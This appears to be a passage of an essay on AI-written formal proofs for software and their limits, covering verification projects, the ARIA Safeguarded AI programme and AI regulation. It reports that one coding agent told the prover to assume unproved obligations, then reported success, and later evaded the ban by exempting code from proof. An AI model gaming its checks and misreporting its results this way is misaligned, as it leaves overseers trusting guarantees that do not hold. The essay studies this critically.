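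These obligations vary widely in strength. For standard hash functions, the AES cipher and one method of key exchange, they establish that the code computes what a mathematical model specifies. For all the newer ciphers designed to resist quantum computers, and for every communication protocol, they mostly establish only that the program avoids errors such as dividing by zero or reading outside an array.

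Philipp estimates that this took 20 to 40 times less human time than comparable work by hand. The estimate is based on one cipher, FrodoKEM. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a similar implementation and proof, while the agent needed about six hours of supervision. The ratio falls from 40 to about 20 when he includes review and the time spent preparing the agent's instructions. He calls the comparison "illustrative only", and a specialist would presumably have been faster than the junior developer. Still, three of the components together took only 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees, so the reduction in human time would be large even if his estimate were five times too high.

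He is unusually frank about what went wrong. SSH is the protocol that administrators use to control remote computers. Its standard derives each encryption key by hashing four items in a fixed order:

key = HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

K is the shared secret, H is a summary of the opening exchange, X is a letter that identifies which key this is, and ‖ joins items end to end. The agent swapped H and X. GNATprove confirmed every obligation because none of them specified the order. The opening exchange with another program also appeared to succeed, because it doesn't use these keys, but the first encrypted message failed. Two copies of the faulty program would have made the same mistake and been able to read each other's messages, so the error showed up only because Philipp tested against OpenSSH, which other people had written.

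The agent's FrodoKEM code had a similar defect. It packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the cipher. All the proofs passed, and so did the published test cases for the smallest version, but the test cases for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

The agent also cheated. When it couldn't prove some obligations in its first attempt at another cipher, it inserted commands telling GNATprove to assume they were true, then reported success. Philipp noticed and prohibited this. The agent later achieved much the same effect by marking many parts of the code as exempt from proof. He couldn't ban the exemption, because code that communicates with the operating system needs it, so a person has to review each use.

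This seriously qualifies Kleppmann's argument. The checker rejects invalid proofs, but an agent can still succeed by changing the statement it has to prove. The risk matters more for guaranteed safe AI than for secunet, because proponents of guaranteed safe AI want to accept proofs from AI systems that may be hostile.

### Signal

Google DeepMind's four-week project on the messaging app Signal came closest to proving what users of a program care about. Kohli and Chaudhuri report in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026) that agents called AlphaProof Code wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the technical paper gives a total of about 6.5 million lines.

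The theorems cover confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy (someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages) and recovery after such a theft. The main proofs assume that attackers have ordinary computers and that the underlying ciphers are sound. A separate proof covers an attacker with a future quantum computer, but only for the secrecy of the opening exchange, and it uses a symbolic model, which assumes that encryption can't be broken without the key.

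The researchers checked a small command-line program built on Signal's library, not the phone app. The program sets up a conversation between two people and exchanges messages. The proofs don't cover the rest of the library or key generation, a well-known source of security failures.

People had to trust about 26,000 lines, which contained the security specifications and a description of how the processor executes instructions. Lean checked the other 6.5 million lines, which were proofs. At 1,000 lines a day, an expert could read the trusted part in 26 working days but would need about 25 years to read the proofs.

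DeepMind's researchers also tested the specifications by putting two historical bugs back into test versions of the program and proving that each violated a security theorem. If the theorems had still held, the specifications would have been too weak to exclude mistakes that real programmers had made. Two bugs is a small sample, and both were already known, but every project of this kind ought to run the same kind of test.

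| Project | What the researchers checked | Main property | What people still had to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | Compiled programs from 123 libraries | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | A model of the processor and Linux, and the converted tests |
| Philipp | 77,700 lines of SPARK | Mostly no run-time errors | The specifications, the exempted code and the compiler |
| Kohli and Chaudhuri | One compiled program built on Signal's library | Private, authentic messages | 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description |

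Philipp's proofs are about source code, so he had to trust his compiler not to introduce faults. The other two teams avoided this by proving properties of the compiled program itself, which used to be so laborious that few people tried.

Some of this is already reaching products. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company is verifying new code in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library behind Windows and Azure, against published standards. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes similar work on cryptographic code already in production, with two commercial AI provers supplying proofs. Technical difficulties remain. For example, according to June slides from Lean (2026), tools inside proof assistants that turn code into proof obligations had not yet worked on large programs.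 Even so, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks AI has already made formal verification mainstream. He is less impressed by announcements that a system is "formally verified", because people mean so many different things by it.

### Where the errors are now

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives an example that is small enough to examine in full. A general-purpose AI translated the zlib compression library into Lean and proved, for data smaller than one gigabyte and every compression level:

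decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The equation, which is what most people would ask for first, would also hold for a program that copied the data without compressing it, or one that used a private format no other software could read. It also doesn't cover what happens when the decompressor receives a damaged or malicious file, because it applies only to files that the same program compressed. The AI's version did pass the library's ordinary tests, and those tests, rather than the proof, make the sillier possibilities unlikely.

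There was also a bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and other services while a Lean program runs. The theorem was still true of the program as Lean defines it, but it didn't cover the runtime, just as Philipp's proofs didn't cover the compiler.

Fixing a shared runtime or compiler helps everyone who uses it, but each program has its own specification, and AI systems now write many of these. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects several studies of how well this works. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the answer, but the examples are easy to check.

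In one case, researchers asked a model that specializes in translating mathematics into Lean to state a deliberately false step, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model stated the step but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so Lean would accept a proof of anything from that premise, including that 3ˣ⁺² is 51. Every specialized translator they tested silently made changes like this, and the ones that were best at translating true statements made them most often.

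In another study, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements as well formed, but only 60.5% had the right meaning, so at least three in ten of the accepted statements were mistranslated. Using a second model as a reviewer is only a partial fix. In a study of specifications for Rust programs, AI reviewers missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

Formal descriptions of existing software can be wrong too. Researchers asked Claude to formally describe how Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, gets those machines to agree. Etcd uses a published method called Raft, and Claude essentially returned the description from the original Raft paper. That description was consistent and passed every check, but it described little of Etcd's own code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for syntax and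 about 46% for agreement with the software.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend using fixed rules to translate code into a proof assistant, instead of asking a language model to interpret it. Anyone who finds a mistake in a rule can then correct it once for every program. This handles half of the problem, matching the formal model to the code. Nobody has a mechanical method for the other half, matching the specification to what people want, because what people want isn't written down in a form that a program could translate.

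Faulty formalizations can still help developers find bugs. The head of Anthropic's coding tool had a model formalize one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. A developer can confirm each of those bugs by looking at the code, even if the specification that led to it was wrong. But a safety guarantee depends on the claim that no bugs remain, which is harder to confirm.

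### Proofs about trained networks

All of these results concern ordinary software, in which a person or an AI wrote each instruction for a purpose. The program that runs a trained network is fairly short and mostly multiplies and adds numbers, while the network's behaviour depends on billions of weights that training has adjusted. A proof that this program never crashes and always does its arithmetic correctly would apply equally to a helpful model and to one trained to deceive its users, because both can run on the same program with different weights.

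Researchers do prove things about the weights as well. The most common property is local robustness. For an image x and a small number ε, it requires that

label(x′) = label(x) whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

For instance, a road-sign classifier might have to give the same answer when each brightness value in a photograph changes by at most one step out of 255. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ altered versions. A proof covers all of them, but it doesn't cover a different photograph or the same sign with snow on it.

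Verifiers usually track ranges of values through the network, which is fast but loses information. For example, if two units, A and B, each pass on the same input between 0 and 1 unchanged, and the network outputs A − B, the output is always 0. But a verifier that records only each unit's range, 0 to 1, can conclude only that the output is between −1 and 1. If the specification requires an output below 0.5, the network is safe but the verifier can't confirm it.

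An exact verifier has to account for how a network's units depend on one another. In many networks, each unit is either off or passing a signal on, so n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Verifiers can rule out most combinations in groups, much as SAT solvers do, but the worst cases remain infeasible to check.

In 2017, researchers verified a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, which became a standard test. Each of its networks has 300 units and takes five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. One property was that the network never indicates that the sky is clear when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Someone could write down this meaningful safety property because each input has a physical meaning.

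There are now more than a dozen neural network verifiers, with a common language for stating properties and an annual competition. They can handle some image classifiers with millions of weights, usually for small changes to one image at a time. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights, but stating the property to verify may be a harder problem than size. People mainly want to know whether any conversation could lead a chatbot to help someone build a weapon, not whether its answer might change when an input number changes by one part in 255. That is hard to state formally because "help" and "weapon" can't be defined as ranges of numbers.

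Machine-written proofs can still do a lot for AI safety by making the software around a network harder to break. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* quotes a researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI systems and whose plans depend heavily on SSH being secure. SSH is also the protocol in which Philipp's agent swapped two fields, so the example shows both why proofs would be useful and how agents can make mistakes when producing them. AI companies also need secure storage for their models' weights, and programs that limit what an agent may do on a network. All of these are ordinary software with fairly definite requirements, and a proof about them holds regardless of what the AI intends, as long as the AI can't get around the proof's assumptions.

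### The old obstacles after 2026

The labour of writing proofs was the obstacle people mentioned most often, and for ordinary software it is largely gone. Bar-Hillel's 1958 objection about finding the relevant facts also now looks settled in mathematics. To prove Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude had to find the relevant results among thousands it had proved itself and many more in existing libraries, and it did so in under two weeks. But Bar-Hillel was talking about getting to the airport, where it is less clear what counts as relevant.

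Specifications have become easier to write only in some areas, and the 2026 projects often borrowed existing ones. Anthropic and Theorem started from tests that programmers had already written and from the zlib standard, Philipp's agents followed published standards for ciphers and protocols, and DeepMind's researchers had decades of work by cryptographers on what it means for a message to be secret. Committees and research communities had spent years agreeing on these documents. No such document exists for an AI system that manages a hospital or advises a government. The figures on faulty translations suggest that people would have to read an AI's draft of one very carefully, and the experts who could do that are as scarce as before.

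World models have gained least, because a proof checker has no access to the world and can't detect when a description of it is incomplete. Of the six features that went with influence, machine-written proofs mainly improve cost and reduce how much people have to write by hand. They do little to make a framework more tolerant of errors. One wrong line among the 26,000 that DeepMind's researchers had to trust could make a theorem worthless, and the checker would still accept its proof.

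A larger version of DeepMind's restored-bug test would help measure how serious this is. A team could take 200 security bugs from a program's history, write the program's specification without looking at them, and count how many the specification excludes. If it excluded 195, a proof that the current version meets the specification would be strong evidence that the program is secure. If it excluded only 120, the proof would still be worth having, but not enough to rely on alone. The same team could try this with past accidents involving AI agents, where specifications are much harder to write, and compare the two scores.

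## Who would require or pay for proofs

Cheap proofs will change little unless companies buy them or regulators require them. Supporters of proved safety can argue that demand will be stronger than it was for the logicists' work, because a program that failed to reason about a soda cup did little harm, while a dangerous AI system could do enough damage that customers, insurers and governments would insist on proof. In ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), the director of a British research programme compares its aim to the assurance people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

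### Where engineers already use proofs

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium chip sometimes divided incorrectly. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 it gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, because five entries were missing from a table it used for division. Intel estimated that an ordinary user would see such an error once in 27,000 years, but customers wanted new chips anyway, and Intel took a $475 million charge. It then invested heavily in formal verification, which it later used on the Core i7.

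Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. Matra Transport wrote the safety-critical part of its control software with the B method, in which engineers start from a mathematical specification, turn it into code in steps, and prove that each step preserves the specification. The 86,000 lines of code required proofs of about 27,800 statements. Software proved about 92% of them, and people proved the other 2,200 or so in roughly seven person-months. For this part of the system, Matra dropped unit tests, which check each small piece of a program separately.

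Aviation regulators accept proofs without requiring them. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for airborne software, lets a manufacturer submit a formal proof in place of some tests if the proof meets the same objectives. The manufacturer still has to run tests on the actual flight computer. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs while developing the A380. Airbus would otherwise have had to pay for those tests, so a proof only had to be cheaper than the tests it replaced.

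Amazon's engineers have used TLA+, a language for describing designs mathematically, since 2011. They described the DynamoDB database in it and ran a program that explores every sequence of events up to some limit. The program found a bug that could lose data, but only after at least 35 steps, a sequence few testers would have tried. Amazon has a commercial reason to look for such bugs, because its storage customers would leave if it lost their data.

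The US defence research agency DARPA paid for a more ambitious demonstration, HACMS, from 2012 to 2017. Researchers rebuilt the software of a small drone and a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, using the seL4 kernel and other verified components. In one test, attackers started with control of the helicopter's camera software and still couldn't interfere with its flight. But this success did not create a market for verified software. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a 2026 letter in SoTA Letters, Nora Ammann, who now directs the British programme, concedes that formal methods "remain a specialist's instrument".

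The harm a failure would cause therefore explains only part of the demand for proofs. Engineers at Intel, Matra and Amazon could also state exactly what they wanted, and the companies that paid for the checking would themselves have suffered from a failure. Even a terrible accident gives little reason to buy a proof if the specification was wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The flight-control software largely met its requirements, but those requirements allowed one faulty sensor to make the software push the nose down repeatedly.

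AI developers may also escape much of the cost of an accident. Suppose a £2 million proof would cut the chance of a £1 billion accident by one percentage point. The proof would be worth £10 million to society, but only £1 million to a company that would have to pay for a tenth of the damage, so the company wouldn't buy it. If a court or a new law made the company pay for 30%, the proof would be worth £3 million to it, and buying it would make sense. The risk of a large AI disaster therefore creates demand for proofs only if someone can make developers pay for the damage or forbid them to take the risk.

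### The argument that nobody would trust the proofs

The 1979 attack on program verification that Birnbaum cited against the logicists was *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis. They argued that a proof in mathematics doesn't convince people by its form alone. Mathematicians read it, explain it to colleagues, and use the result in other work, which usually exposes mistakes. A proof about a program is long and tedious, and hardly anyone will read it or use it again, so it doesn't get the same scrutiny. They added that programs keep changing, that a small change can require a very different proof, and that specifications of real programs are themselves complicated.

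Some potential buyers agreed. Allan Pomerantz, a computing manager at a Philadelphia company, wrote in *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that he had found the journal of "no practical use" since joining its publisher in 1973. He was grateful for an article explaining why he should not look for formal proofs of his company's programs.

Leslie Lamport, who later created TLA+, also wrote to the journal. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*, he thinks the article made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions, because it framed the choice as between sensible engineers who ignored verification and naive enthusiasts. He admits there were quite a few naive enthusiasts.

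Proof checkers have answered the first complaint, since nobody had to read the proofs that Claude wrote from the fuzz tests. Machine-written proofs also weaken the complaint about change, since an AI can try to repair a proof overnight when someone edits the code. The complaint about specifications still holds. De Millo and his colleagues were right that people have to examine something together before they trust it, but people can now examine the specification and the checker instead of the proof.

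Under the British programme, ARIA funds teams in its cybersecurity projects only if they publish all their specifications and proofs, so that outsiders can inspect them. It also invites teams to verify the proof checkers themselves. An AI that searches hard enough for a proof may instead find a flaw in the checker that lets a false theorem pass.

### Britain's plan for gatekeepers

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, launched Safeguarded AI in April 2024, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). ARIA set aside £59 million for the programme over four years. David Dalrymple, the first author of the main paper on guaranteed safe AI, was its director. The programme is the largest attempt to put that paper's framework into practice.

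ARIA planned a "gatekeeper", a workflow with three jobs for AI. One set of models would help experts write a mathematical description of, say, a power grid, together with a safety specification. Another would search for proofs. A third process would train a controller for the grid in a way that made its behaviour easier to prove things about. The controller would go into service only if a verified checker accepted the proof. One sample specification was roughly

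P(someone is harmed, and would not have been if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000

A blackout that would have happened anyway wouldn't count against the AI.

ARIA wanted to disprove three objections: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that a provably safe controller couldn't compete on performance, and that even if it could, "no one would really use them". To answer the third objection, it wanted an organization to run a provably safe controller in production. By its end, the programme was meant to demonstrate a system that beat existing methods on performance and robustness in at least one narrow field, and that would be worth billions of pounds if fully deployed. Balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, so a 1% saving would have been worth £70 million.

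The thesis also suggested why the most powerful AI developers might accept gatekeepers. It treated them as players in a game who could agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees until the world had defences against rogue AI. In ARIA's simplified model, the agreement could be stable if the wait was under 15 years and guaranteed systems delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted ones in the meantime. A player who expects a short wait and decent profits has less reason to break the agreement. The thresholds depended on the model's assumptions, but the plan considered adoption from the start.

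ARIA funded mathematicians to design the modelling language. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were working on applications by April 2025. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled how the chains operate. ARIA planned to give the machine-learning work and £18 million to a single non-profit, and it paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing bids.

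### The change of plan

ARIA stopped that competition in November 2025, just before the bids were due. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had told colleagues it was "more likely than not" that they would select no team. Over the previous year, every leading model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought most of the abilities the non-profit was supposed to develop would soon come from AI companies. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed.

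This was probably a good decision. Within a year, general-purpose models from Anthropic and agents from Google DeepMind were writing proofs millions of lines long, and £18 million would have bought little that could compete with them.

ARIA later cancelled the second phase of applications too, although existing projects could finish. It had hoped to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was much less risky than an open-ended chat service. This would have reduced the overall danger only if companies kept their most dangerous models from the public, and ARIA concluded that events had disproved that assumption. The cancelled phase would also have been the main test of whether a grid operator or drug manufacturer wanted a gatekeeper. Because that test never took place, the programme hasn't shown that they would refuse one.

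Ammann took over as director in 2026, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. In the revised thesis of May 2026, ARIA judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely and said it would concentrate on making society more resilient. The £18 million went to an open-source toolkit for AI agents that write models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's most ambitious hope is that the toolkit will become something like Codd's relational model and the SQL software built on it, with AI agents as the main users.

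Cybersecurity comes first among the applications, partly because AI is making attacks cheaper. It is also easier to specify than most of the physical world, since a remote attacker can only send bits to a program. For example, the call for proposals suggests a verified server for SSH, the remote-control protocol that Philipp's agent got wrong. ARIA cites a test with 12,504 specifications as evidence that AI can now do the work. Off-the-shelf models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in a verification tool for Rust and 27% in Lean.

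ARIA is now funding eight projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and on code in millions of Android devices. Each team works in eight-week rounds. It spends six weeks building and verifying a component, and then an independent red team attacks the component for a week. In the last week, everyone reviews the results and chooses a harder target. A team that started in September 2026 has time for seven or eight rounds before the funding ends in November 2027.

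### What would count as success

ARIA will have succeeded in a narrow sense if, by the end of 2027, it has a working toolkit and convincing examples of AI-assisted proofs on important systems. Reviewers will look at the specification, the realism of the threats it covers, how well the component held up against the red team, and whether AI helped people do more than they could have done alone. But the call describes adoption by the operators of critical systems as the programme's "ultimate test of success".

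HACMS met only the narrow standard. Its software withstood expert attackers, but formal methods were still for specialists nine years after it ended. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS at DARPA, now runs ARIA, so she knows this history well. The main difference today is that proofs are much cheaper than they were in 2017. If cost was the obstacle, the new components should spread faster.

Even so, there are reasons to expect slow progress. ARIA estimates that a robust defence against software attacks would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year to the world. The estimate relies partly on old figures for the cost of cybercrime. More importantly, it adds up benefits to millions of organizations, none of which has to pay for its share. Ammann points out in her letter that operators already have a backlog of known security fixes, often because installing them would interrupt a working system.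 Operators who delay free patches may also delay installing verified replacements.

ARIA has tried to address this in its contracts. Teams own the systems they build, but if they take no steps toward selling or deploying one within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may reassign the commercial rights or require them to release the work openly. The end of 2028 is therefore a better date for judging the programme than the end of 2027. The programme will have changed practice if a water company or telephone network is then paying to maintain a verified component. If the only users are other funded researchers, it will have repeated HACMS at a lower cost per proof.

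None of this would establish that gatekeepers for powerful AI are practical. The current projects protect ordinary software, some of which surrounds AI systems. ARIA no longer expects to show a formally verified controller running part of the economy before the funding runs out.

### What AI rules ask for

The rules for the most capable models mostly ask developers to evaluate them, describe how they manage risks, and report incidents.

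| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | What developers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models with systemic risk | Standardised evaluations, including adversarial tests; risk assessments; incident reports; adequate cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, and incident reports |
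| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | US House bill, not law | Model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments |

A developer can comply with the two laws in force without proving any theorem about its model. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to requiring a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Signatories must explain why a model's risks are acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that explanation.

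A safety case can include a proof. For the warehouse cart, the developer could prove that the cart always stops in time if its brakes reach a certain strength and the floor is dry, then use brake tests and floor inspection records to show that both conditions hold. The proof would replace many road tests of the braking rule but not the evidence about brakes and floors. A chatbot's safety case would have to consist almost entirely of tests and monitoring.

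US proposals would mostly strengthen this kind of evidence. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July 2026, would place heavier duties on larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it would arguably make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

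Two more proposals had appeared by early December, both described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Both proposals rely on evaluations. The liability rule might increase demand for proofs more than any technical requirement would, because developers would expect to pay for a larger share of the damage.

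Public money follows the same pattern. In October 2026 the British government promised another £120 million to its AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about twice Safeguarded AI's entire budget. The government was responding partly to security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

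Those incidents suggest where regulators could start. Under a rule modelled on DO-333, a company could submit a proof that its test environment has no route to the internet, in place of some of an auditor's attempts to break out. The company would save money on audits, and the regulator wouldn't have to demand a theorem about the model itself. But Anthropic found that a misconfiguration had connected its tests to the internet, and ARIA excludes misconfiguration from the attacks its cybersecurity projects are meant to stop. A proof about the software alone would have missed the mistake, so the rule would have to require a proof that also covers the settings in use on the day of the test.
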